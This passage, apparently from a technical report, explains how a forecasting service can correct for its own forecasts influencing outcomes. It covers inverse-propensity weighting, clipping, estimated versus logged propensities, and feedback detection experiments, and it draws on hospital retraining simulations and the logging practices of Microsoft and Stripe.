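This danger is smaller in forecasting because the weight 1/(1 − eᵢ) depends only on how the operator published the old forecasts, so it is the same for every candidate forecaster. But 50 prominent questions carry half of the total weight in the example, so a candidate that does well on those by luck will look better than it is.

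### When exclusion alone is enough

In the example, exclusion gave the wrong overall average, but the outcomes within each group were right. A forecaster that can tell prominent questions from obscure ones would learn 60% for prominent questions and 20% for obscure ones from the withheld questions alone, without weights. In general, exclusion is enough for training if the model conditions on everything that drove publication. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for logs with missing outcomes in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*. The gaps can bias the estimate unless, given the recorded data, they are unrelated to the missing values.

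The condition is easy to break by accident. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, simulate a recommender that normally uses one feature of each user but uses a second as well for one day. Its engineers then drop the second feature to save effort and retrain on that day's log. The log is complete, but the new model ignores a feature that helped determine the recommendations, and its click rate falls. The rate recovers a day later, once the training log comes from a system that uses only the first feature. In a trial where two versions of the recommender trained on a shared log, the damage lasted for the whole trial. A forecasting service would make the same mistake if it chose what to forecast based on clients' requests and then trained a model without those requests as an input.

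The model must also be flexible enough to fit the truth. *Three Methods for Training on Bandit Feedback* (Mykhaylov, Rohde and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this by fitting a straight line to a curve. Without weights, the line follows the curve where data are plentiful and misses it elsewhere. Weights move the line towards the region where accuracy matters, but a flexible model fits both regions without them. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) proves that the same holds for kernel ridge regression, a family of methods that ranges from straight lines to very flexible curves. If no model in the family matches the truth, training without weights produces the best approximation for the wrong mix of cases.

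Weights may have little effect on large neural networks because these networks are so flexible. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affect a network early in training, but that the effect fades with further passes over the data if the network can fit every training label. A language model that makes many passes over a few thousand yes-or-no questions might well fit every label. Even with correct weights, the operator would then have a forecaster much like the one exclusion would have produced. Penalising large parameters restored some of the weights' effect, but Byrd and Lipton considered this an odd way to control it.

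An operator who can train without weights still needs them for scoring. A forecaster that correctly assigns 60% to prominent questions and 20% to obscure ones has expected Brier penalties of 0.24 and 0.16, which average 0.20 over all 1,000 questions. Its average on the withheld questions alone is 0.168, which makes it look better than it is.

### Questions that were certain to be published

Suppose the service published all 500 prominent forecasts. Only the withheld obscure questions enter the sum, and they contribute 100 yeses, so the weighted average is 100/1,000, or 10%. The missing 30 points are the prominent questions' share of the true figure. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) gives the general rule that the size of the bias is the expected outcome over the cases that had no chance of being tried.

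Without publication, the yes rate for prominent questions could have been anything from 0% to 100%. The data therefore show only that the overall rate lies between 10% and 60%, and more data of the same kind won't narrow that range. Similarly, Swaminathan and Joachims point out that if the old system never tried some option, a new system can remain worse than the best one however much training data it has.

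*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) describes three partial remedies: restricting the options, restricting the systems considered, or extrapolating. A forecasting service wants to know about one fixed policy, publishing nothing, so it can realistically only extrapolate from similar questions or make no claim about the questions it always publishes. Extrapolation is risky when the service always publishes those questions because they are unusual. In the example, applying the obscure questions' 20% to the prominent ones would be wrong by 40 percentage points.

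### The cost of large weights

A probability just below 1 satisfies the assumptions but may leave very little usable data. A common measure is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted cases that would give roughly the same precision:

(Σ weights)² / Σ (weights²).

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 5,556, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/5,556, or about 180. The operator forecast 1,000 questions and kept 500, but has only about as much information as 180 would give. If the service had published prominent forecasts with probability 0.99, it would have withheld about five of them, each with a weight of 100, and the effective sample size would be about 20.

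In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained language models on text written by an out-of-date copy of the model, using weights to correct for the difference. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the correction failed at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half the actual sample size. In the example, the effective sample size of 180 is also below half, at 36% of the 500 questions kept. But their threshold may not apply to forecasting, since in their setting the error left by one update made the next one worse.

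Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which statisticians call *self-normalising*, can reduce the noise. Suppose the operator happens to withhold 60 prominent forecasts instead of the expected 50, and 36 of those questions end in yes. The plain weighted average is (360 + 100)/1,000, or 46%. The weights now add up to 1,100, so the self-normalised average is 460/1,100, or about 42%. Over repeated draws on the same 1,000 questions, the plain average would typically miss the true 40% by about 5.2 points and the self-normalised average by about 3.6.

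Self-normalising can also hide a serious problem. Bottou and colleagues warn that it gives wrong results if the data cover some kinds of case poorly. When the service publishes every prominent forecast, the self-normalised average is 20%, which looks reasonable. With the plain version, you can at least detect the problem, because the weights add up to 500 instead of 1,000.

Another remedy is to *clip* the weights by setting a maximum. Bottou and colleagues set any weight above the maximum to zero and then work out how wrong the result could be. In the example, a maximum of 5 removes all the prominent questions and turns the estimate into a range from 10% to 60%. Bottou and colleagues report this uncertainty separately from the uncertainty due to limited data, because more data from the same experiment will reduce only the latter. If the uncertainty from clipping is large, the operator should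 randomise differently.

Swaminathan and Joachims instead clip large weights, reducing them to the maximum. With a maximum of 5 and self-normalising, the estimate in the example is 33%, which is 6.7 points too low. Clipping also raises the effective sample size from 180 to about 312 and reduces the typical sampling error from 3.6 points to about 2.5. With 1,000 questions, the bias outweighs this reduction in sampling error. With fewer questions, the sampling error grows and the bias stays the same, so the clipped and unclipped estimates would be about equally accurate at around 140 questions. Below that, the clipped estimate would probably be more accurate.

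There is no agreed way to choose the maximum. Bottou and colleagues got consistent results using the fifth-largest weight, though they admit that the theory requires choosing the maximum before seeing the data. Swaminathan and Joachims suggest dividing the largest logged probability by the smallest. In the example, this gives a maximum of 0.9/0.1 = 9, which barely clips anything and produces an estimate of 37% without self-normalising. For language-model training, *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, 2026) proposes a maximum that varies with the model's confidence, and proves that it replaces a potentially unlimited source of error with a limited one, while adding some bias.

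The choice of score also matters, because the log score has no upper limit. With a weight of 10, a forecast of 1% for an event that happens adds about 9.8 to the total under the Brier score and about 46 under the log score. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on simulated data with rare but enormous values. Estimates using clipped weights and self-normalised weights both had a variance of about 134. The paper's own method, which shrinks very large weighted values, had a variance of 0.3. Its bias was greater, at 0.6 against 0.05 or less, but its total error was far smaller.

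### Propensities logged at the time and estimated afterwards

An operator who never logged the propensities can try to estimate them from what the service published. The estimates can even work better than the true propensities. In the draw where the operator withheld 60 of the 500 prominent forecasts, the estimated chance of withholding is 60/500 = 0.12, so each of those 60 questions gets a weight of 8.33 instead of 10. The 36 yeses then count as 300, and the weighted average is exactly 40%. Over many draws, the typical error is about 3.3 points, compared with 5.2 for the plain average with true propensities.

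*Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) explains that the true weights add variability that the estimated weights cancel out. In *On true versus estimated propensity scores for treatment effect estimation*, Herren and Hahn (2023) derive the variance for data that fall into distinct groups, as in the example, and broadly confirm this. They also show that a modified estimator can make good use of the true propensities, so a log is still useful.

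The advantage of estimated propensities over true ones depends on having few features and a correct model of what drove publication. In *When is the estimated propensity score better?*, Su, Mou and colleagues (2023) prove for a standard model that estimated propensities do better only if the number of cases is at least on the order of the square of the number of features. For 1,000 questions, this allows roughly 30 features, which is very few for questions written in ordinary language.

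Estimates are least reliable for the questions with the largest weights. *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* (2021) gives the example of two cases with a true probability of 0.05, which an analyst estimates as 0.01 and 0.09. Each estimate is off by only 0.04, but the weights become 100 and 11 instead of 20 each. For a forecasting service, these cases would be two questions whose forecasts it almost always publishes.

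A worse problem arises if the operator didn't record what drove publication. Suppose the service listed the published forecasts but didn't record which questions were prominent. It published 500 of 1,000, so the operator estimates a propensity of 0.5 for every question and gives each withheld question a weight of 2. The weighted average is then 24%, the same as under exclusion.

The usual checks don't catch this error. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) describes a common check, which is that the average weight should be about 1 if the propensities are correct, with published questions counted as zero. Here the weights add up to 1,000 for 1,000 questions, so the average is exactly 1 and the data pass. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, prove that the data always pass this check when an analyst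 estimates propensities by counting and leaves out a hidden cause. Self-normalising the weights doesn't remove the bias.

They illustrate it with a recommender that has two items. One appeals to 70% of users, while the other appeals to everyone in a minority and nobody else. The old system mostly showed the niche item to the minority, so it looked very popular in the log. With two million records and propensities estimated by counting, the weighted estimates wrongly favoured showing the niche item to everyone, unless the old system had chosen nearly at random. Weighting by the true propensities gave the right answer.

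### Errors in logged propensities

A log made at the time can also be wrong, most simply by recording the intended probability instead of the one the system used. Saco requires the log to contain the probability passed to the random draw, after any safeguards have changed it. Suppose a service calculates 0.95 for prominent forecasts and a safeguard lowers this to 0.90. If the log records 0.95, each withheld prominent question gets a weight of 20 instead of 10. The weighted average becomes 70%, or about 47% with self-normalising.

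Saco's suggested check would find this mistake. The operator groups questions by logged probability and compares each group's probability with the share of its questions that were published. Here the service published 450 of the 500 questions logged at 0.95, when about 475 would be expected. But the check can't prove that a log is correct. A log with 0.5 for every question in the example would pass, because the service published half of them.

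Behnamnia and colleagues tested the effect of random error in the propensities. They trained classifiers of handwritten characters on logs from a system that was right 79% of the time. With correct propensities, seven training methods reached accuracies between 85% and 89%, and mild noise made almost no difference. With extreme noise, five of the methods fell to between 77% and 82%, and the other two to 27% and 22%. Small random errors seem tolerable, but the test is less relevant to a log that omits prominence, because those errors are systematic and correlated with the outcome.

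Recalculating a probability later is not a safe substitute for logging it, even when the operator still has the same model. Developers often use one program to generate text from a language model and another to train it. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same word or word fragment, even with identical models and inputs. The difference was small on average but reached 1.0, the largest possible, in extreme cases. Li and colleagues therefore require the program that generates the text to report the probabilities it drew from. If a language model chooses which forecasts to publish, its operator should do the same. Microsoft's Decision Service, described by Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*,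 records each probability when it makes the choice.

If a hidden common cause remains, the operator can calculate a range of possible answers by assuming a limit on its strength. Such ranges also depend on accurate propensity estimates. In experiments in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), propensities became harder to estimate as the number of options grew. An older method then classified almost every alternative as unsafe and returned the existing policy, while a newer method that corrects for estimation error still found improvements.

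## Controlled experiments: detecting influence and measuring the harm of ignoring it

An operator with accurate propensities can remove the influence of forecasts from the training labels without measuring it. But random withholding deprives readers of forecasts, and the operator loses much of its data, so it helps to know first whether the influence exists and how much damage it does if ignored. Researchers detect influence by changing predictions at random and looking for effects. They have mostly measured the damage in simulations, by retraining models on labels that the models' own predictions altered.

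### Adding noise to live predictions

Wager, Chamandy and colleagues at Stanford and Google studied this problem in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2014). Their example is a model that predicts whether a search result is news. The search engine features results that the model rates as newsy, more people click on them, and the model treats the extra clicks as evidence that the results are news. In a large system of connected models, engineers don't know every route by which a model can affect its own inputs, so they can't switch off each one in a small experiment. Stopping the model entirely may cause other programs to fail.

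The researchers add a small random number to each prediction before publishing it, and they log that number. This noise is independent of everything else that could affect later predictions, so if tomorrow's predictions tend to be higher when today's noise was positive, today's published predictions must have affected them.

Wager and colleagues define feedback for each case as

(tomorrow's prediction, given that the model published today's) − (tomorrow's prediction if the model had never published anything).

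Nobody can observe the second term, but the noise makes it possible to estimate how feedback varies with the prediction. In the simplest version, feedback is proportional to the published prediction, with slope γ. The estimate of γ is

Cov(tomorrow's prediction, today's noise) / Var(today's noise),

which is the slope of a straight line fitted to a plot of tomorrow's predictions against today's noise. With n independent cases, its standard error is about

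(standard deviation of tomorrow's predictions) / (standard deviation of the noise × √n).

Precision therefore depends on the ratio of artificial to natural variation. News, trends and chance also move tomorrow's predictions, which obscures the effect of the noise. Doubling the noise improves precision as much as quadrupling the number of cases. For example, if the standard deviation is 1 for tomorrow's predictions and 0.1 for the noise, 5,000 cases give a standard error of 0.14. That is small enough to detect a slope of 0.5 easily, but too large to detect a slope of 0.1.

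An operator can also reduce the natural variation. Today's prediction usually gives a good estimate of tomorrow's, so the operator can subtract that estimate before fitting the line. If the remaining variation has a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error in the example falls to 0.04.

Wager and colleagues tried a more flexible version, which fits a curve instead of a line, on a model that a search engine was using. They had about 100,000 data points and used half to fit the model and half to simulate feedback over five periods. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds, enough to move a prediction from 50% to about 52.5%. They added the artificial feedback to historical data, using about six rules that increased certain features after high predictions.

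The method recovered the rough shape of this feedback, even though the rules broke its assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction. However, the researchers gave the fitting program the expected location of a sudden jump. The pilot is good evidence that the method can find a known effect in realistic data, but it doesn't show whether the search engine's real predictions had any feedback.

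A service that revises its forecasts every day could use the same method. If noise raised Monday's published forecast for a ferry line and Tuesday's forecast came out higher as a result, publishing Monday's forecast had some effect. But it might not have affected any passengers, because a forecasting agent that searches the web could have raised Tuesday's forecast after finding an article that quoted Monday's number.

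To measure influence on the event itself, the operator can use the outcome in place of tomorrow's prediction. Suppose that raising a forecast by ten points makes an event five points more likely, the noise has a standard deviation of five points, and the events have close to even odds. The operator would then need about 3,100 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the influence, or about 78,000 if the influence were a fifth as strong. The noise adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, to the expected Brier penalty on each question.

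### Assigning predictions at random

In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a more drastic test, in which a coin toss decides whether to predict yes or no for each case, regardless of the evidence. Apart from the predictions, the cases given a yes then differ from those given a no only by chance, so a large enough difference in outcomes must come from the predictions. Researchers can run this test while they are still collecting labels, before they have a model.

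The paper uses a chi-squared test, which measures how far the two groups' outcomes are from what one would expect if predictions had no effect. At the usual threshold, the test gives a false alarm one time in 20. If the share of yes outcomes is α₀ after a prediction of no and α₁ after a prediction of yes, the formula for the number of cases in each group is

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²],

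where 3.841 is the threshold. For outcome rates of 50% and 55%, the expression in the upper brackets is 0.9975 and the one in the lower brackets is 0.005, so N is about 770. For rates of 50% and 51%, N is about 19,200. A difference one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many cases.

These numbers are too low for reliable detection, although Gower-Winter and Krempl present them as the minimum for it. The formula sets the expected test result equal to the threshold. Actual results vary around that value, so the test misses the influence about half the time. Statisticians usually aim for at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call the *power* of a test. This takes about twice as many cases as the formula gives, or roughly 1,570 per group for the five-point difference and 39,200 for the one-point difference.

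A forecasting service could compare the outcomes of published and withheld forecasts. It could hardly randomize the forecasts themselves, for example by telling the public that a ferry line will close when that prediction was chosen at random. The same formula applies if the service withholds half of its forecasts, and detecting a five-point difference with 80% power would then take about 3,100 questions in total. If it withheld only one forecast in ten, it would need about 8,700, because the small withheld group limits the precision of the comparison.

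### Influence too weak to detect

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term *regions of indistinguishability* for effects that can't be reliably detected with a given number of cases. In simulations with 10 to 10,000 cases per group, these regions shrank as the groups grew, but very small differences remained undetectable even with 10,000.

A service that withholds half of its forecasts on 500 questions with roughly even odds would often miss an influence smaller than about 12 percentage points. With 5,120 questions, the size of Turtel and colleagues' training set, the limit would be about four points.

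At 500 questions a day, FutureWorld would reach that number within a couple of weeks. However, forecasts can't change the answers to many of its questions, such as those about the weather. If forecasts shift the probability of the outcome for only one question in ten, by five percentage points, the average difference is half a point and the test needs about 157,000 questions per group. If the operator could identify the susceptible questions in advance and test only those, 1,570 per group would be enough. An exposure log would help identify these questions, since it shows which forecasts reached people who could act on them.

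Opposite effects can also cancel out. If forecasts make ferry closures five percentage points more likely and school dropouts five points less likely, a test that pools equal numbers of both will probably find no effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test can detect predictions' influence on outcomes but can't rule it out. They also don't account for delays in learning the outcome. An operator who tests only settled questions could be misled if forecasts affect when an event happens as well as whether it happens.

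The researchers knew of no data set built to study this kind of influence, so they tried the test on real data from the Open Bandit Dataset, which records recommendations on the fashion website ZOZOTOWN. The site had sometimes placed recommended items at random, so they treated an item's position on the left or right of the page as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position made a statistically significant difference to clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87).

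The effect in the men's data was tiny, with a correlation of 0.004. When the researchers repeatedly drew smaller samples, they detected it in 52% of samples of 100,000 and 9% of samples of 10,000. The rarity of clicks made detection harder. In samples of 1,000, balancing the numbers of clicks and non-clicks raised the detection rate from 5% to 23%.

The study shows that an operator can run the test on an ordinary log after the fact, provided that the system made some of its choices at random and recorded them. It gives no evidence about how often forecasts change outcomes, because the position of a shirt on a web page is not a forecast.

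### Hospital models retrained on their own effects

Most of the evidence on harm comes from medicine. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, where about 10% of the patients died. They trained models to predict death and then simulated what would happen if doctors believed the predictions. Whenever a model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, the simulated doctors switched the patient to palliative care and the patient died. This changed the patient's label from "survived" to "died", and the next version of the model was trained on the changed label. When a model wrongly predicted that a patient would survive, the label stayed the same because the patient died despite treatment.

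In a hospital simulation, the researchers compared three ways of running a model over two decades of data. Retraining on unaffected labels worked best, never retraining came second, and retraining on the affected labels was worst.

A common accuracy measure, the *AUC*, did not reveal the problem. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to one who survives, so it depends only on how the model ranks patients. In one test, the model's risk estimates rose for all patients, but their order stayed roughly the same. The AUC therefore remained stable over 50 updates, while the false positive rate, the share of survivors the model predicted would die, kept rising from its initial 20%.

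How much damage the affected labels do depends on how many clean ones the model already has. Adam and colleagues proposed detecting the loop by checking whether the model's hit rate, the share of recorded deaths that it predicted, changes after its release. They counted how many new cases this took and measured how far the false positive rate had moved by then:

| Original training cases | Initial false positive rate | New cases before detection | False positive rate at detection |
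|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 40 | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 440 | 5.1% |
| 100 | 20% | 30 | 45.6% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 20 | 19.2% |

A few dozen new cases more than doubled the false positive rate when there were 100 original cases, but the rate barely changed when there were 1,000. Gower-Winter and Krempl later rebuilt this detection method from its description and found it less consistent than random assignment, even with ten times as much data. The method can also flag other changes in the world as influence.

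These simulations assume that doctors always follow the model. When Adam and colleagues let them follow it only some of the time, the false positive rate generally rose more slowly. Readers of a public forecast are probably more like these doctors, since few would act on a single number. The simulations therefore show how the damage happens, but they are a poor guide to how large it would be in a forecasting service. World events are also much less alike than intensive-care patients, so a model may be less likely to apply a wrong lesson from one event to others.

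Adam and colleagues also tested dropping cases from retraining. The ideal correction would drop exactly the labels that the predictions had changed, which is possible only in a simulation. Dropping every case in which the model had predicted death came closest to this ideal. This is similar to dropping exposed outcomes, because only those cases could have been affected. However, dropping them improved the AUC in these data even when predictions had no influence, so avoiding influenced labels can't explain all of the method's success.

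### Finding the affected labels afterwards

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) tried to find the affected labels by examining the data and mostly failed. If operators could do this reliably, they would have less need for a log.

Researchers could use a model's false positive rate to estimate how many labels had changed. Suppose the rate is 20%, every false positive changes a label from "survived" to "died", and 1,000 new patients have the label "survived". Those 1,000 are the 80% of would-be survivors whom the model correctly predicted would live, so 1,250 patients would have survived without the model. The other 250 now have the label "died", along with the patients who would have died anyway.

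Telling the two groups apart is hard. The researchers tried three methods on data sets about income and credit risk. One used the model's confidence, and the other two measured how each case affected the model's accuracy. On the income data, all three found randomly corrupted labels better than chance, but they had more trouble with labels that the model had corrupted. On the credit data, none of them found the model's corruptions better than chance. This makes sense, because these wrong labels match the model's predictions and so don't stand out. A log of which predictions reached a doctor would narrow the search to the exposed patients, though it couldn't show which of them would have lived.

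Adam and colleagues had more success at slowing the damage. On the hospital data, setting the model's cut-off the usual way gave a false positive rate of 19%. A stricter cut-off, with a rate of 9%, performed slightly worse at first but better over the long run. Keeping the original training data also helped. Frequent updates did much more harm than rare ones when a sliding window discarded old cases, but update frequency made no noticeable difference when data accumulated. Large neural networks deteriorated faster than simple models because they can fit wrong labels more closely.

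The comparison of windows seems relevant to forecasting, where developers have good reason to prefer recent events. A service that retrains only on last month's outcomes could soon be training entirely on events that settled while its forecasts were in circulation.

Hospitals often test a model in a *silent trial*, in which no doctor sees its predictions. Adam and colleagues point out that a silent trial can't reveal this problem, because nobody acts on the predictions. But for the same reason, its outcomes are clean training data, much like those of withheld forecasts.

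Predictions can also affect the labels for later models that predict something else. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a simulation study from Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York. If doctors use a model to prevent sepsis, they also prevent some deaths. A new model that predicts death will then train on altered outcomes, even though nobody saw a prediction of death. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) warns that developers of intensive-care models often overlook how treatment affects the outcomes they train on.

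### Repeated retraining

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyzed mathematically what happens when an operator keeps replacing a risk score with one trained on the latest outcomes. They call this *naive updating*. They assume that a higher score leads to more intervention, which lowers the risk, so the higher one score is, the lower the next one will be.

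Suppose that 60% of a certain kind of patient would need emergency care without intervention, and that each percentage point on the score lowers the true risk by half a point. The first score is 60%, which lowers the risk to 30%. The second score is therefore 30%, which leads to less intervention and a risk of 45%. The third is 45%, the fourth 37.5%, and the scores settle at 40%. If each point on the score lowered the risk by a full point, the scores would alternate between 60% and 0% forever. Liley and colleagues prove that, in general, the scores end up alternating between two values if each extra point lowers the risk by at least a point near the balance point, where the score equals the resulting risk. They settle if the response is weak enough.

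A settled score isn't necessarily useful. The 40% score is correct for patients whose doctors act on it, but the untreated risk is still 60%, so a doctor would be badly wrong to conclude from the score that a patient could safely go without treatment.

Liley and colleagues also show that influence can make a better model look worse. In a simulated example, a crude first model gives every patient one of two scores and misses the true risk by 0.124 on average. A more suitable type of model replaces it and has an average error of 0.056 if nobody intervenes. But if doctors have acted on the first model's scores, the replacement trained on the resulting outcomes has an average error of 0.197. A hospital that compared 0.124 with 0.197 would probably go back to the crude model.

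The interventions in this example are unusually strong. They reduce the risk of patients above the crude model's cut-off and raise it for those below, as if the hospital had moved its resources from one group to the other. True risk then changes abruptly at the cut-off, and the second model's smooth curve can't fit that change. The example proves that such a reversal can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it does.

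Among other remedies, they suggest keeping a random hold-out group for whom nobody calculates a score, which is the same as random withholding. For most public forecasts, this probably harms those left out less than it would in medicine, though withholding a forecast of a flood or a bank failure could do serious harm.

Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) gives a more optimistic analysis. Hardt assumes that each outcome is the sum of a stable part, which the model can't affect, and the model's last prediction multiplied by a constant β. Retraining then converges to a multiple of the stable part if influence is weak enough or training penalises large predictions heavily enough. So if influence is positive and equally strong for every case, the retrained model eventually ranks cases correctly.

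Hardt also shows how to measure influence without an exposure log, by comparing three successive versions of a model. Suppose 20% of a certain kind of ferry line would close if forecasts were zero, and β is 0.5. If the first forecast is 20%, the next two are 30% and 35%. The second increase is half the first, which gives a β of 0.5, and subtracting the influence leaves the 20% that would close anyway.

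A forecasting service could rarely rely on this result. Hardt notes that the method fails when the environment changes for reasons other than the forecasts, as it nearly always does with world events. For example, if rising fuel prices added five points to closures before the third version, the forecasts would be 20%, 30% and 40%. Because the steps would be equal, the operator would conclude that β is 1, twice its true value. Correct rankings are also not enough for a service that publishes probabilities. Without the fuel-price rise, these forecasts would converge to 40%, double the rate at which the lines would close if forecasts were zero.

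### Models that look accurate because they do harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows why it is unsafe for an operator to monitor a model's accuracy after release instead of keeping exposure records.

Their main example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer but wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with a good prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

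Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two groups are equally large and that under radiotherapy 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months, against 50% of those with fast-growing tumours. After the change, only 30% of those with fast-growing tumours survive. The gap between the groups has doubled, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better. Its AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, which a hospital that monitored only the AUC would take as a success.

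A rise in the AUC isn't always a bad sign either. If the hospital had previously treated nobody and then used the model to treat patients with slow-growing tumours, a rise would mean that those patients were living longer. In the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, interpreting a change in the AUC requires knowing whom doctors treated before they had the model and how they used its predictions, and accuracy figures don't include this information. In their simulations, harmful models kept or improved their AUC even when the treatment effects were of ordinary size, and the AUC of some rose by more than 0.1.

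They also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then its use either changed no treatments or changed only treatments that made no difference. This doesn't contradict Perdomo's proof about calibration, because Perdomo's forecaster keeps adjusting its forecasts to the outcomes it influences, while van Amsterdam and colleagues compare a single fixed model before and after doctors start using it.

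A forecasting service could make a similar comparison by publishing some forecasts and withholding others at random. Suppose it forecasts a 40% chance for each of a set of events. If 40% of the events with withheld forecasts happen, but 55% of those with published forecasts do, publication added 15 percentage points on average. The service would need an exposure log to separate the two groups. Equal rates in both groups would be weaker evidence of no influence, because the theorem is about a model with a single yes-or-no feature. With richer data, publication could make some events more likely and others with the same forecast less likely, and these effects could cancel out.

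According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the best way to find out whether a medical model does harm is to give a random selection of doctors access to it and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. This works because different doctors have different patients. It doesn't work for a forecast of whether a ferry line will stay open, because all the line's passengers share one outcome. Even if a service emails the forecast to a random half of its subscribers, the line will either stay open or close for both halves, so there are no separate outcomes to compare.

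The service therefore has to randomise over events instead of readers, and a presidential election may have only a few dozen comparable events. Randomising over readers can still show whether people who receive the forecast cancel more bookings, but working out how many cancellations it takes to close the ferry line would require a separate model of the business.

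## What deployed systems record, and how their logs go wrong

A service that randomises which forecasts it publishes needs a log that stays accurate through months of ordinary use. Companies that recommend articles or screen payments have built such logs, because their systems also change the data they later train on. Engineers at Microsoft, Stripe and Pinterest described theirs between 2016 and 2018. The companies may work differently now, but a forecasting service could easily repeat the mistakes those engineers reported.

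### Microsoft's log of choices and outcomes

The Decision Service, which Agarwal and colleagues built at Microsoft, makes choices such as which news story to put at the top of a page. For each choice, it records the context (what the system knew about the reader and the stories), the action it chose, the probability of choosing that action, and the reward, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The program that makes the choice logs the first three immediately under a unique key. The reward arrives later, often from a different computer, and a separate program uses the key to join it to the choice.

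On the home page of Microsoft's news site, MSN, the service followed its current best model about two-thirds of the time and picked a story at random the other third. With 30 stories to choose from, the model's top-ranked story would have about a 68% chance of being picked, and each of the others about 1.1%. Even with this much randomness, readers in a two-week test on one part of the page clicked over 25% more often than they did with the editors' ordering. MSN made the service its default for logged-in readers in early 2016.

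The joining program waits the same amount of time after every choice (ten minutes on MSN) before passing anything on for training. If no click has arrived by then, it records a zero. Without this wait, stories that attract fast clicks would enter the training data first and look better than they are, a problem called delay bias.

Delay bias can be much worse for forecasts. Suppose a service asks on 1 March whether each of 100 ferry lines will close by the end of June, and 40 close at an even pace over that period. By the end of April, 20 questions have settled, all as yes, because no question can settle as no before the deadline. A model trained on the settled questions would learn that ferry lines always close. To prevent this, the operator should hold back every label until the question's deadline and some extra time for settlement have passed, even if the line closed months earlier.

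Recording a zero when nothing arrives is also riskier for forecasts than for clicks. On MSN, a missing click is itself the outcome, but a missing report of a ferry line's closure may only mean that nobody looked hard enough. FutureWorld discarded the questions it couldn't answer, which can cause a different bias. Suppose 40 of 100 lines closed, and a search finds the answer for 90% of those but only half of the lines that kept running. Discarding the rest leaves 36 closures among 66 lines, which raises the apparent closure rate from 40% to 55%. The log therefore needs a separate entry for "no answer found", and the operator could have someone investigate a random sample of those cases.

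### Payments that Stripe let through

Stripe processes online payments and blocks those its model scores as likely to be fraudulent. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes retraining such a model after a year with the same features, method and amount of data. The new model was much worse. Stripe never learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent, so the new model had trained only on payments that the old one let through. Manapat writes in the abstract of an earlier talk with the same title that a model trained this way becomes biased towards the kinds of fraud its predecessor missed.

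Stripe's first remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked, and to count each of them 20 times in training. Payments it would have allowed anyway kept a weight of 1. Manapat illustrates this with invented numbers. Out of a million payments, 100,000 have a risk score above the cut-off of 50. Stripe lets 5,000 of these through and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which implies about 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds have scores below 50. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Stripe couldn't have calculated this figure if it had blocked every risky payment.

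A forecasting service could do the equivalent by withholding a random 5% of the forecasts it would otherwise publish. It is more likely than a payment service to train on the wrong labels without noticing, because blocking a payment hides the outcome, whereas after a forecast is published the outcome is still visible but the forecast may have changed it.

Letting fraud through costs money, so Stripe later made the probability of letting a payment through depend on its score. It let through many payments with scores just above 50, where the model was least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those with a score of 100. For each payment, Stripe logged the score, that probability, what the model would have done and what Stripe did.

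This made Stripe's accuracy estimates unstable. They covered a rolling 90-day window and jumped whenever a heavily weighted payment, with a weight as high as 10,000, entered or left it. A forecasting service that almost always publishes its most important forecasts would have the same problem. It would do better to withhold forecasts more often where readers lose little by it, and to set a minimum chance of withholding every other forecast it wants to learn from.

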